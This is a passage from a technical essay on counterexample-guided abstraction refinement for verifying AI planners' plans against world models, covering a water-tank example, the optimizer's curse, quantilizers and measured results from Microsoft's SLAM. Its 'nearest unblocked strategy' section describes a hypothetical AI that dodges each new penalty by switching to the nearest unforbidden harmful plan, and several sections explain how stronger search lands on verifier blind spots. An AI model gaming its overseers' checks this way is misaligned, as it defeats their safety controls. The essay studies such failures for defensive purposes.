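The paper also argues, without a full proof, that fast algorithms are unlikely even to get close to the best answer in general. The problem is hard because of *irrelevant states*, which are neither dead ends nor bad and can go on either side of the split. When there are none, the best separation is unique and a fast algorithm finds it. The paper's tool therefore counts irrelevant states as bad and runs that algorithm. This always removes the false alarm, though it may create more cells than necessary.

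NP-hardness applies to finding the best way to remove one false alarm. It does not affect the correctness of the result or the guarantee that the loop ends. The number of false alarms still to come is a separate matter, limited in general only by the number of detailed states.

In the tank example, it matters how the verifier groups the irrelevant states. The split at 80 grouped them with the dead end. If the verifier had grouped them with the bad states instead, it would have put level 60 in its own cell, and a second false alarm would have made it do the same with 40. The plan would have passed with five cells instead of four. More importantly, those cells would reflect little except the route this plan took. A plan that starts at 45 cm and adds 20 cm twice is also safe. It passes at once in the model split at 80, but it would raise a new false alarm in the five-cell model.

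### When the detailed model is infinite

With exact water levels, the tank has infinitely many states, so the termination theorem doesn't cover it. The loop still stopped because a few well-placed splits were enough to reach an answer, but in general it may run forever. Checking infinite models is undecidable, as *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) notes, so no splitting rule can make the loop end with the right answer in every case.

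Suppose a controller has an error that doubles every second, and the system is unsafe if the error exceeds 1. The error starts at exactly zero, so it stays there and the system is safe. The verifier starts with one cell for errors from 0 to 1 and cuts off only the bad states after each false alarm. It first splits the cell at 0.5, since larger errors would exceed 1 after doubling, then at 0.25, then at 0.125, without end. Giving zero its own cell would have finished the proof in one step, although the same policy produced the less useful model in the tank example. If the controller runs for only k seconds, the loop ends after k splits.

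The loop never finishes, even though this system only ever occupies one state. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* describes the same problem in software, giving a single-state program for which refinement by this kind of backward calculation never arrives at an exact abstraction. Clarke and colleagues avoid the problem because their method divides a finite set of states, so it must eventually run out of ways to divide them.

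The doubling example is safe only if the error is exactly zero, because any disturbance, however small, would eventually make it unsafe. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty in verifying physical systems to such cases, and proves that for *robust* safety claims over a limited time, a search for a proof always settles whether the claim is true. A safety claim is robust if the system stays clear of the boundary of the safe region. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a related result for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. If such a system can reach a given set of states and the claim that it can is robust, a proof exists even when the run has no time limit. Both results concern logical proof search, not CEGAR, and neither guarantees a short search, but they support keeping a margin.

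### Chance, hidden states and opponents

In a probabilistic model, a single bad run is often not enough to show that a plan violates its specification. Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance of overflow, and the abstract model contains two sequences that end in overflow, with probabilities of 0.6% and 0.7%. Each is within the limit alone, but together they total 1.3%. The counterexample is therefore the pair, and the verifier has to replay both sequences in the detailed model. If only one is possible there, the counterexample was a false alarm.

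Sometimes no finite list of runs is enough to show a violation. Suppose the chance of an eventual overflow must be below 1, and the tank has a 50% chance of overflowing in each second. Overflow is then certain in the long run, which violates the requirement, but the runs that overflow within n seconds have a total probability of 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is below 1 for every n.

Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, study models that combine chance with open choices, such as what a person nearby might do. They show that lists of runs, tree-shaped models and ordinary Markov chains all fail as counterexamples for some safety specifications. One reason Markov chains fail is that they fix every choice. Suppose a plan must keep either the risk of overflow or the risk of shortage below 1%. To show that the plan fails,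 the verifier may need one set of choices that raises the risk of overflow to at least 1% and another that does the same for shortage.

Their counterexample is instead a small model of the same type as the original, with a record of how its states match those of the abstract model. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm can find one from which nothing more can be removed. Checking it against the detailed model requires matching every choice and probability, not just following a path. The refinement loop otherwise follows the same pattern.

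Partial observation also makes verification harder, because the verifier has to consider histories of observations as well as states. A person who sees only a gauge must act the same way whenever the gauge has shown the same readings, even if the tank's true level differs. With two possible readings at each step, there are about a thousand histories after 10 steps and a billion after 30. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2017), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs*, note that checking partially observed models generally takes time exponential in the number of states, whereas checking fully observed ones takes polynomial time, and that many questions about partially observed models are undecidable. They consider only safety over a fixed number of steps, where a finite set of finite runs is always enough for a counterexample, and prove that their refinement loop is sound and complete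 in that setting.

A verifier can sometimes avoid this difficulty. If the plan is a fixed controller and no other choices are left open, the verifier only has to track the controller's memory alongside the state of the world. If other people's choices remain, the verifier can assume that those people see everything. This gives them more options than they really have, so a proof still holds, though the verifier may reject plans that are safe against people with limited information.

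*Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2005) extends the loop to games, where an opponent tries to make the plan fail. Its loop searches for a plan instead of checking a given one. In each cell of the abstract game, the planner can make a move only if it is available in every detailed state in the cell, while the opponent can make any move available in at least one. This weakens the planner and strengthens the opponent, so a plan that wins in the abstract game also wins in the detailed one.

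A counterexample here is a *spoiling strategy*, a complete set of replies by which the opponent keeps the planner below its target. In the paper's example, the detailed game has eleven states and the planner must secure an average reward of at least 0.5. The first abstract game lets the opponent hold the planner to 0.15. Splitting one cell raises this to 0.25, and splitting another raises it to 0.6, which exceeds the target, so the loop stops. The planner could have secured 0.7 in the detailed game, but the loop did not have to compute that value. A target of 0.65 might have required more splits.

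The method terminates on finite games, but in the worst case it ends up with the detailed game. Checking a given plan is easier than finding one. If the plan depends only on the current state, checking it takes polynomial time in the number of states, because fixing the plan leaves a one-player problem. The general method for finding a plan takes exponential time. The paper suggests that the opponent can also represent uncertainty about the model, which makes the plan robust to modelling defects. This covers only the defects that the modeller has given the opponent as moves.

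### Where planner capability enters

The theorems on checking a plan hold no matter what proposed it. The proposer's capability matters because it changes which plans the verifier receives. The tank example shows two of the effects separately. In each row below, every fill adds 20 cm, and the loop starts again from the original three cells.

| Plan | Final level | Margin | Where the loop splits | Cells at the end |
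|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fills from 40 cm | 80 cm | 20 cm | 80 | 4 |
| Two fills from 60 cm | 100 cm | 0 | 80, 60 | 5 |
| Three fills from 20 cm | 80 cm | 20 cm | 80, 30 | 5 |
| Three fills from 40 cm | 100 cm | 0 | 80, 60, 40 | 6 |

Removing the margin requires one extra split, and so does adding a fill. The differences are tiny because the tank has only one variable and every fill is the same size.

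A stronger search tends to reduce the margin when the score rewards getting close to a limit. Suppose the owner wants the tank as full as possible, and the planner tries n safe plans whose final levels are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100 cm. The fullest tank ends up, on average, 100/(n + 1) cm below the brim, which is 10 cm with 9 plans and 0.1 cm with 999.

On a uniform grid with cells w cm wide, the verifier may overstate the starting level by up to w cm, and each fill except the last can add up to w cm to that error. A plan with k fills and a margin of m cm is certain to pass if kw ≤ m, provided that 100 cm is a cell boundary. This requires at least 100k/m cells. For two fills, a margin of 10 cm requires 20 cells and a margin of 0.1 cm requires 2,000. With three such variables, the grids need 8,000 and 8 billion cells. CEGAR may need far fewer, as it did in the tank example,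 but none of the theorems above guarantees that it will.

One remedy is to give the planner a stricter limit than the verifier uses. If the planner must stay below 95 cm while the verifier proves safety against 100 cm, the margin is always at least 5 cm. Forty cells are then enough for two fills, however hard the planner searches. The owner loses 5 cm of capacity, and every other limit the planner might approach needs its own margin.

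More capable planners will probably also visit more of the model. CEGAR saves work by leaving states grouped together until checking a plan requires telling them apart. If a planner only fills the lower half of one tank, the verifier never has to refine the rest of the model. If it learns to use a drain, a heater and a second tank, it brings in new variables, each of which can multiply the number of cells. Ten yes-or-no variables have about a thousand combinations, and twenty have about a million. Verification then approaches the amount of work needed to check the detailed model, though these results don't establish how quickly.

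A more capable planner can also help the verifier, because checking suggested splits is much easier than finding good ones. The planner could submit a proposed set of cells with its plan, and the verifier would build the abstract model from them and see whether the proof succeeds. As long as the verifier works out the moves between cells itself, a poor suggestion wastes time but can't cause a false pass. This is the most plausible way to keep the work of verifying each plan manageable as planners improve, though the verifier still has to handle however many cells the proof needs.

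### One plan and many plans

A verifier that keeps its splits can reuse them on later plans. After the three fills from 40 cm, the tank's model has splits at 40, 60 and 80. The other three plans in the table then pass without further refinement. As long as the detailed model stays the same, the total can't exceed N − k splits over any number of plans, so a long series of similar plans may need very few splits per plan.

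A new type of plan can require further refinement. If the planner starts at 40 cm and makes four fills of 15 cm, again ending at exactly 100, the existing cells produce a false alarm and the loop has to add splits at 85, 70 and 55. An improving planner keeps producing new types of plan, so the work saved by reusing splits depends on whether the existing ones are enough to verify the new plans.

Keeping every split also enlarges the model that each later check has to use. The verifier could instead store splits in a library and load only those that seem relevant. It can merge cells again without losing soundness, though some false alarms may recur. Even with perfect reuse, each plan needs at least one check, so a planner that submits a million plans creates at least a million checks.

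### Time limits and refusal

A developer can limit the total verification time by giving the verifier a fixed time for each plan and refusing any plan it hasn't proved safe by then. Stopping early doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every abstract model in the loop is sound. The total is then at most the time limit multiplied by the number of plans.

However, the verifier rejects some safe plans. If it could make only two splits per plan and started from scratch each time, it would accept the first three plans in the table and reject the fourth. The fourth plan is safe, and no other plan in the table delivers more water or leaves the tank fuller. With a stronger planner, more of the best-scoring plans are likely to be safe plans that the verifier rejects, since they tend to be long and run close to the limits. Verification then stays manageable, but the user gets less and less of what the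 planner can offer. Saving the splits from an unfinished attempt would help, because a later attempt could continue from there.

Refusal is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. That is true of an idle tank but not of one that is already filling, because someone has to close the valve. As with the warehouse robot, each approved plan must therefore leave a fallback that the verifier has already proved safe.

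### Why the loop never adds pipe pressure

No amount of refinement would have prevented the burst pipe in the earlier example. Refinement starts from a false alarm, and the burst never raises an alarm because the detailed model records only the water level. The sudden closure is safe in that model. Once the abstract model is fine enough to show this, the verifier finds no violation and stops.

More time would not help either, because each split only divides a set of water levels into smaller sets. Splitting can go no further than the detailed model itself, which leaves out pressure and so treats two situations with the same water level but different pressures as a single state. One version of Chatterjee and colleagues' method starts with no variables and adds those that appear in the proof that a proposed plan is impossible. These variables come from the detailed model, so this version can't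 add one that the detailed model lacks.

If pressure were missing only from the abstract model, the loop would work well, because every plan that closes the valve would raise an alarm. The verifier would replay a ten-second closure, find a harmless surge, classify the alarm as false and add pressure to the abstract model. It would reject a plan with an instantaneous closure, because the replay would show a surge beyond the pipe's rating.

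Adding a variable missing from the detailed model requires a second loop around the first. People or monitoring software compare what happens in the world with what the detailed model allows. When they find a mismatch, someone has to work out the cause, change the detailed model and run the verifier again.

The outer loop has much weaker guarantees. The inner loop can check each counterexample exactly because it can compute what the detailed model allows. The outer loop relies on observations, which may show that something is wrong without showing what. If the tank ends up emptier than predicted, the cause could be a burst pipe, a slow leak or a faulty sensor. There is also no finite list of missing variables to work through, so the outer loop has no equivalent of the termination theorem. Each new variable also enlarges the detailed model and raises the limit on the number of splits.

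The two loops also affect earlier approvals differently. Splitting a cell only removes behaviours from the abstract model, so a plan that passed will still pass after any further split. Adding pressure as a variable in the detailed model, however, can reveal that an approved plan is unsafe. After each such addition, the developer has to withdraw the approvals that the new variable might affect and recheck those plans.

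The outer loop also depends on which quantities people measure and which plans they have tried. A level sensor would give no warning before the pipe burst, but a pressure gauge could, if the owner made the planner speed up the valve closure in stages instead of going straight to the fastest. The approximation that gives 0.04 bar for a ten-second closure gives about 0.4 bar for one second and about 4 bar for a tenth of a second, so the gauge would show the trend well before the pressure reached the pipe's limit of 16 bar. However, the owner would need a reason to fit a pressure gauge to a tank whose model contains only water levels.

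## Why a stronger search is more likely to land on a model's errors

A more capable planner can also make a false pass more likely, even if the model and verifier stay the same. When a model omits something, some of the plans that pass the check are unsafe. The chance that someone carries out an unsafe plan depends on how many of them pass and how the planner chooses among all the plans that pass.

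### One plan in a million

Suppose one in a million passing plans is unsafe because of an omitted detail, and these plans always score higher than the safe ones. A planner that picks a passing plan at random takes a risk of 10⁻⁶. A planner that examines N independent passing plans and takes the best will choose an unsafe plan if it meets even one. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

This is about 0.001 for a thousand plans, 0.63 for a million and 0.95 for three million.

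For small risks, the probability is close to N times the unsafe share. To keep the risk at 1%, at most one passing plan in a hundred million can be unsafe if the planner examines a million plans, and one in a hundred billion if it examines a billion. Testing can't easily establish such low rates. Supporting a rate of one in ten thousand took 30,000 error-free checks, so by the same rule, a rate of one in a hundred million would take 300 million.

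The calculation assumes that leaving out the detail makes unsafe plans look better. The next table relaxes that assumption. It assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and gives the chance, per million choices, that the best-scoring plan is unsafe.

| Passing plans examined | Omission doesn't affect scores | Unsafe plans score one standard deviation higher on average | Unsafe plans always score highest |
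|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 17 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 80 | 632,000 |

If the omission has no effect on scores, searching harder adds no risk. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) gives an example from planning with imperfect models, in which errors in irrelevant variables grew throughout a simulated run without affecting the planner's decisions. A moderate scoring advantage raises the risk much more slowly than the first calculation suggests.

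Leaving a hazard out of a model tends to make plans that skip precautions look better than they are. Precautions usually take time or money, and a model without the hazard includes that time or money but not the benefit. For example, closing the valve slowly only wastes time in a model without pressure. Other omissions make a plan look worse than it is, and a stronger search avoids those plans.

The calculation also assumes that the plans are independent. If the million plans are a thousand families of near-identical variants, and each family is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the planner has only a thousand independent chances and the risk falls back to about 0.001. But a planner that keeps improving its best plan can reach a rare plan much faster than random sampling. If the tank's planner starts with a ten-second closure and keeps halving the time because each cut improves the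 score, nine halvings bring it below a thirtieth of a second, where the surge reaches 24 bar. The planner would need to examine only ten plans, however rare such closures are among all the plans that pass.

Directed search doesn't always have this effect. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the reward that several planners predicted with the reward they received. Every planner overestimated its reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. A purely gradient-based planner, which follows the slope of the predicted score, overestimated the most at the longer horizons. However, the paper found no evidence that combining gradients with random sampling exploited the model's errors more than sampling alone did.

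### The optimizer's curse

A model can mislead a planner even if its errors average out to zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in two steps. The "winner" is the option with the highest estimate, and the "best" is the option with the highest true value.

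1. The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best option's true value.
2. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. The gap is therefore at least as large as the best option's own error, which averages zero.

So the expected disappointment can't be negative. If all the options have the same true value and their errors are independent and normal, the expected disappointment equals the expected largest error. That is 0.85 standard deviations for three options, 1.54 for ten, about 2.5 for a hundred and about 4.9 for a million.

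A stronger search can lead to a false pass if the verifier relies on a point estimate. Suppose every available plan would actually fill the tank to 103 cm, and the model predicts each final level with an independent error of 1 cm. A planner seeking a pass submits the plan with the lowest predicted level. With a hundred plans, that prediction averages 100.5 cm, so the verifier usually rejects it. With a million plans, it averages 98.1 cm, and the verifier passes a plan that overflows the tank.

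The excess optimism grows slowly with N, the number of plans examined. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that use learned visual models, puts it at about σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. Examining a million plans instead of a hundred less than doubles it. The formula assumes that the candidates are fixed in advance, but many planners use early results to decide what to try next. Omitted details can also produce errors that are far from normally distributed. The level-only tank model is nearly right about most plans and badly wrong about a few, so the chance of finding a large error grows almost in proportion to N, as in the one-in-a-million calculation.

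The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more, because chance errors are then less likely to determine which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reported that their original simulation had exaggerated this effect. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21, not 0.05.

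A stronger search is also less likely to land on the model's errors when plans share them. If the model misjudges every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so the planner can't favor a plan because of its error. An omitted detail does the most damage when it affects only a few plans, as pressure does.

Running the model more often doesn't remove such an error, because every simulation of the fast valve would leave out the pressure. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use extra computation when planning. Scoring more candidate actions makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Simulating each candidate more often reduces random variation but not bias.

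### Longer horizons and the need for data

A planner that looks further ahead has more policies to choose from. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyzes the consequences when the planner has to estimate its model from data. The planner is given the possible states S, the possible actions A and the reward for each action. It uses n samples per state and action to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each next state, then computes the policy that would be best if those estimates were exact.

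A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the planner gives to later rewards. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and γ = 0.99 to 100. The real task has its own discount factor, γₑ, and the planner may use a smaller one.

Their first theorem concerns Π, the set of policies that are optimal for some set of transition probabilities. When γ is 0, the planner maximizes only the immediate reward, so barring ties Π contains one policy. As γ rises, no policy leaves Π. Unless every state offers the maximum reward, Π eventually contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

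The second theorem limits how much reward the planner can lose compared with the best policy for the real task. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(γₑ − γ)Rmax / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

Rmax is the largest reward available in one step. The first part is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it disappears when the planner uses the task's own discount factor. The second part is the cost of planning with an estimated model:

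- One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the total reward at stake grows with the horizon. The other appears because an error in predicting one step can recur at every later step.
- The logarithm appears because the estimates have to be accurate for every state, action and policy in Π at once. The more policies there are, the more likely it is that chance errors make one of them look much better than it is. This is the same selection effect as before.
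- More samples reduce the error in proportion to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

To keep the second part below a loss of ε, the bound requires

n = 2Rmax² × log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the data requirement by 16, even before counting any growth in Π. If the permitted loss also doubles, because twice as much reward is at stake, the factor is 4. With ten states, two actions, Rmax = 1, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies in Π, a 10-step horizon requires about 270,000 samples of each action in each state, and a 20-step horizon requires about 4.4 million.

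In this small example, expanding Π from one policy to 1,024 only doubles the requirement. In a system with a million states, log|Π| could reach about 700,000, which would make the requirement for each state and action tens of thousands of times larger than for a single policy.

These figures are upper bounds on how much data a deeper planner needs, and they are probably far too pessimistic. Jiang and colleagues also tested the pattern directly on 1,000 randomly generated systems with ten states and two actions, using between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps. The task's discount factor was 0.99, but on average the planner did best with a much lower one, and the best value rose as the data increased. So a planner with a poor model can do better by looking less far ahead.

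The theorem is less reassuring about detail the model leaves out. It assumes that the model has the right states and that the data cover every action in every state, including valve closures that nobody has tried. It also bounds lost reward, not the chance of an accident.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

Developers who discover a bad plan can forbid it, but the planner may then choose a very similar one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that this is predictable. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As the AI improves, it begins planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to a drug the programmers haven't penalized, then to paying people to administer heroin, and then to advertising it. Each penalty rules out the last plan, and the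 next-best plan is the most similar one that the penalty missed.

The argument depends on three conditions. The AI must search for anything that produces the desired result, so that it looks for another plan if one is blocked. There must be too many possible plans for anyone to list all the close substitutes, which rules out a game like noughts and crosses. And the AI must lack a complete definition of what people want. A chess program meets the second condition but not the third, because the rules define a win exactly.

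Patching starts by allowing every plan and then forbids particular ones, so any gap in the list could lead to an accident. With CEGAR, the verifier starts by rejecting most plans, so a gap in the refinement only means that the owner misses out on a good plan. Arbital similarly recommends a set of approved strategies instead of a growing list of forbidden ones.

The comparison is less favourable for the outer loop, in which people add missing variables to the detailed model. Suppose the owner responds to the burst pipe with a rule that the valve must take at least a second to close. The planner might then stop the flow by switching off a pump, which can also cause a surge. Adding pressure to the model is a better repair because it covers every surge that the model's equations describe, whatever its cause. But the planner may then fill the tank so fast that water slops over the rim while the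 average level stays below 100 cm. Each repair removes a class of unsafe plans, but a stronger planner is better able to find the next one. Whether this process ends depends on how many safety-relevant details the model still lacks, which nobody can determine from the model itself.

A commenter on the Arbital page, addressed by the author as Paul, accepted most of the argument but doubted its importance. He thought a system that maximises a goal subject to ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so sensible developers wouldn't build one. The author suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems would maximise anything over a rich set of options. The same issue arises for a verifier with an incomplete world model if its planner picks the best-scoring plan from all those that pass.

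### Wide uncertainty

The most direct response is to over-approximate, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, until no unsafe plan passes. The planner can then examine any number of plans without raising the risk.

This works if the model's set of possible outcomes includes what would really happen under every plan the planner could propose. Adding uncertainty to the variables already in the model isn't enough. If the tank's model allowed for a 5 cm error in the water level, a plan that ended at 90 cm and slammed the valve shut would still pass. The modeller would have to allow for the pipe failing whenever the valve closes faster than it has in the past. The modeller could do that without a theory of water hammer, but would have to suspect that valve speed matters.

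Very wide uncertainty ranges also make the verifier reject useful plans, so there will be pressure to narrow them. If the narrower ranges are wrong for one passing plan in a million, and the errors make those plans look better, the original calculation applies again.

### Goals that can be fully met

Another solution is to give the planner a goal it can fully achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications to be bounded, and explain in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy one completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once a planner has met its target, it does not need to keep searching through stranger plans.

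The tank example shows why the task must be bounded as well. The safety specification, a level of at most 100 cm, can already be satisfied completely. The problem is the separate instruction to fill the tank as fast as possible, which keeps the search going until it finds the fastest plan. "Fill the tank to 95 cm within ten minutes" would be a bounded task.

Suppose the planner examines random passing plans and stops at the first one that meets its target. If a share p of passing plans is unsafe and all of those meet the target, while a share q of the safe plans meets it, the chance of choosing an unsafe plan is about

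p / (p + q)

If p is one in a million, an easy target that half the safe plans meet gives a risk of about two in a million. A target that only 1% of them meet raises the risk to one in ten thousand, and one that only one safe plan in a million meets raises it to one half. So a bounded goal helps a great deal when it's easy to meet, but hardly at all when it's extremely demanding. The planner must also stop once it finds a plan that meets the target. If it goes on to maximise its estimated *probability* of meeting the target, it is still optimising.

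A related method works even if the score has no upper limit. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as an error-tolerant alternative to a maximiser. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top share q of plans. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely to be chosen as in a purely random choice, so if a purely random choice carries risk p, the quantilizer's risk is at most p/q. With q at 1% and p at one in a million, the risk is at most one in ten thousand, however many plans the quantilizer examines. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. It also raises the questions of how to estimate the error in the scores and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

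The limit p/q applies to a single choice of a complete plan. If a quantilizer chose each of three steps separately with q = 1%, a dangerous sequence could become up to a million times more likely than under random choice. The method also depends on a source of plans in which dangerous ones are already rare. They might not be rare if the source is itself a strong optimiser.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a similar agent, which picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Randomising helps in the paper's examples because the states with false rewards are the ones the agent prefers. The paper notes that it would achieve nothing if the false rewards were scattered at random. An omission from a world model meets the same condition when it raises the scores of the plans it affects.

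### Staying near known data

A developer can also penalise plans that differ too much from those in the records. *Search or Scoring?* reports that a search started from demonstrated plans stays where the prediction errors are smaller. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) adjusts how far ahead the planner looks based on an estimate of how much error builds up around each state.

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse combines each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value, so that uncertain estimates count for less. Suppose true scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors in estimates for a familiar type of plan have a standard deviation of 1, the remedy halves those estimates. If the errors for an unfamiliar type have a standard deviation of 3, it divides those estimates by ten. A familiar plan with an estimate of 2 then gets 1,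 and beats an unfamiliar plan whose estimate of 6 shrinks to 0.6. If the errors had the same standard deviation for every plan, the remedy would correct the expected disappointment but leave the ranking unchanged, so the same plan would be chosen. Someone also has to supply the probabilities, an issue Ben-Haim raises.

Unlike refinement, this approach can catch an omitted detail that nobody has identified. If the tank's records contain only slow closures, a sudden one is unusual even though the model has no pressure variable. But the developer has to compare valve movements, because the fast plan would look ordinary if only water levels were compared. A familiar plan can also become dangerous after an unrecorded change, such as a plumber replacing the pipe with a weaker one.

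The planner can still choose a penalized plan if the predicted reward is large enough, and a strong search will tend to find plans that are farther from the data than the developer estimated. A firm limit on that distance prevents the first problem but not the second. Like Delgrange's proposal to leave poorly explored routes uncertified, it also rules out untested kinds of plan, and finding such plans may be the main reason to want a more capable planner.

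## Measured cost of refinement in existing verification tools

In theory, a refinement loop may finish after one split or continue until it has rebuilt the detailed model. Results from working tools also vary widely. Microsoft's tool left about 3% of checks on Windows device drivers undecided. In an annual competition that covers a wider range of programs, the three top-ranked tools left between 38% and 55% of checks without a usable answer.

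Most of the measurements come from software verification. The program corresponds to the plan, the specification is a rule the program must never break, and the detailed model combines the program's code with a description of the environment it runs in.

### Windows device drivers

A device driver is a program that lets an operating system control hardware, and a faulty one can crash the whole computer. Microsoft's SLAM project brought CEGAR to C programs and supplied the engine for Static Driver Verifier, which checks that drivers follow the rules for calling Windows. *The Static Driver Verifier Research Platform* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2016) lists an environment model among the parts that each programming interface needs. This model is C code that calls the driver and stands in for the rest of Windows, so it serves as a world model.

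SLAM's abstract model keeps the program's structure but replaces its data with *predicates*, statements such as "x = y + 2" that are either true or false. Each round of refinement adds predicates. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example. A program sets x equal to y, adds 1 to x, may change an unrelated variable a, and reports an error if x equals y + 2. The first abstract model ignores all values, so it allows the error. The replay shows that the error would require y + 1 = y + 2, which is impossible. The tool then adds the single predicate "x = y + 2", and the proof succeeds.

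If the three variables are 32-bit integers, they have 2⁹⁶ combinations of values, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The abstract model needs one yes-or-no variable and one round of refinement. It never has to represent *a*, because the error doesn't depend on it.

For the main test, Microsoft's testers ran 69 drivers against 83 rules, which makes 5,727 checks. The test suites included drivers with planted defects, sample drivers and drivers that ship with Windows, ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 lines of code. The second version of the engine, SLAM2, gave these results:

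| Outcome | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before refinement started | 2,477 | 43.3% |
| Passed by refinement | 2,551 | 44.5% |
| Defect reported | 512 | 8.9% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 171 | 3.0% |
| Gave up because refinement stalled | 16 | 0.3% |

In the first group, a quick analysis showed that the driver could never reach the code that would break the rule. That left 3,250 checks for refinement, which failed on 5.8% of them. Successful checks were fast, taking SLAM2 at most about 26 seconds per proof and about 5 seconds per defect, judging by the checks on which both versions of the engine agreed.

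### Behind the false-alarm rate

Ball and colleagues report that SLAM2 cut false alarms from 25.7% to under 4%. The 25.7% seems to come from adding the 6% of checks that gave no useful result to the 19.7% of reported defects that were false, although these percentages have different denominators. As a share of all checks, the two kinds of failure together fell by less, from 6.7% to 3.3%.

Better refinement doesn't explain all of that improvement either. When the testers ran the old engine, SLAM1, with the newer rules and environment model, its failure rate was 3.0%, slightly lower than SLAM2's. SLAM1 reported more false defects than SLAM2 (51 against 2) but left fewer checks undecided (123 against 187).

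Some of SLAM1's apparent successes were probably wrong. Ball and colleagues found that it sometimes removed moves from the abstract model that the real program could make, which breaks the simulation condition. SLAM1 reported a pass on 64 checks where SLAM2 ran out of time or memory. They suspected that this error caused many of those passes, though they didn't investigate each one. An unsound tool can therefore appear to need less time or memory than a sound one.

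The environment model made a bigger difference for drivers written for a newer, higher-level interface. In the earlier release, 75 of 300 reported defects were false. In the next release, none of the 271 reported defects was false with either engine, and only 2 of 5,202 checks gave no useful result. Ball and colleagues mainly credit the improved rules and environment model. They also note that drivers for this interface are much smaller because the interface handles common tasks for them. An AI developer might get a similar benefit by making the planner build plans from a small set of well-understood actions.

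Investigating a false defect can show an engineer that the environment model allows something impossible. An omission from that model, such as the missing pressure variable in the tank example, may trigger no warning. Comparing two engines exposes mistakes in the engines, but it would not expose omissions from the environment model because both engines use the same one.

### The same checks with a different engine

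Microsoft also ran SLAM2 against YOGI, an engine that combines proof with testing, on the same 5,727 checks. SLAM2 left 194 undecided and YOGI left 209. According to Ball and colleagues' breakdown, there were only 85 checks, or 1.5% of the total, that neither engine could decide. YOGI reported a proof for 96 of the checks that SLAM2 left undecided, and SLAM2 decided 124 of the checks that YOGI couldn't.

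Many of the failures therefore came from how an engine searched for a proof, not from the lack of a short one. Some of YOGI's proofs may be wrong, since SLAM2 found true defects in eight checks that YOGI had passed. Even so, running two different engines and accepting a sound proof from either would reject fewer safe plans.

SLAM stalls when a false alarm yields only predicates that the abstract model already has. This can happen because the tool builds its abstract models approximately to save time, so an impossible run may survive even after the tool has added the right predicates. To make stalling less likely, SLAM2 looks for several contradictions in the same run, but this adds predicates that every later check has to include. Ball and colleagues wanted a way to remove those that turn out to be irrelevant.

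Microsoft required its own drivers to pass Static Driver Verifier before they could ship with Windows 7. It replaced the verifier's engine, SLAM, with Corral in Windows 8.1. BLAST, another early tool for C programs, began as academic software. *Static Verification "Under The Hood"* reports that BLAST needed serious further development before it could check Linux drivers intensively.

### The software verification competition

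The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests many tools on the same public tasks, each consisting of a program and a property, such as never reaching an error or always terminating. Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that the latest round had 36,402 tasks in C. Each run was limited to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. The 2025 round had the same limits and 33,353 tasks. UAutomizer won the overall ranking in both years, according to its developers' *Awards* page (ULTIMATE, 2026).

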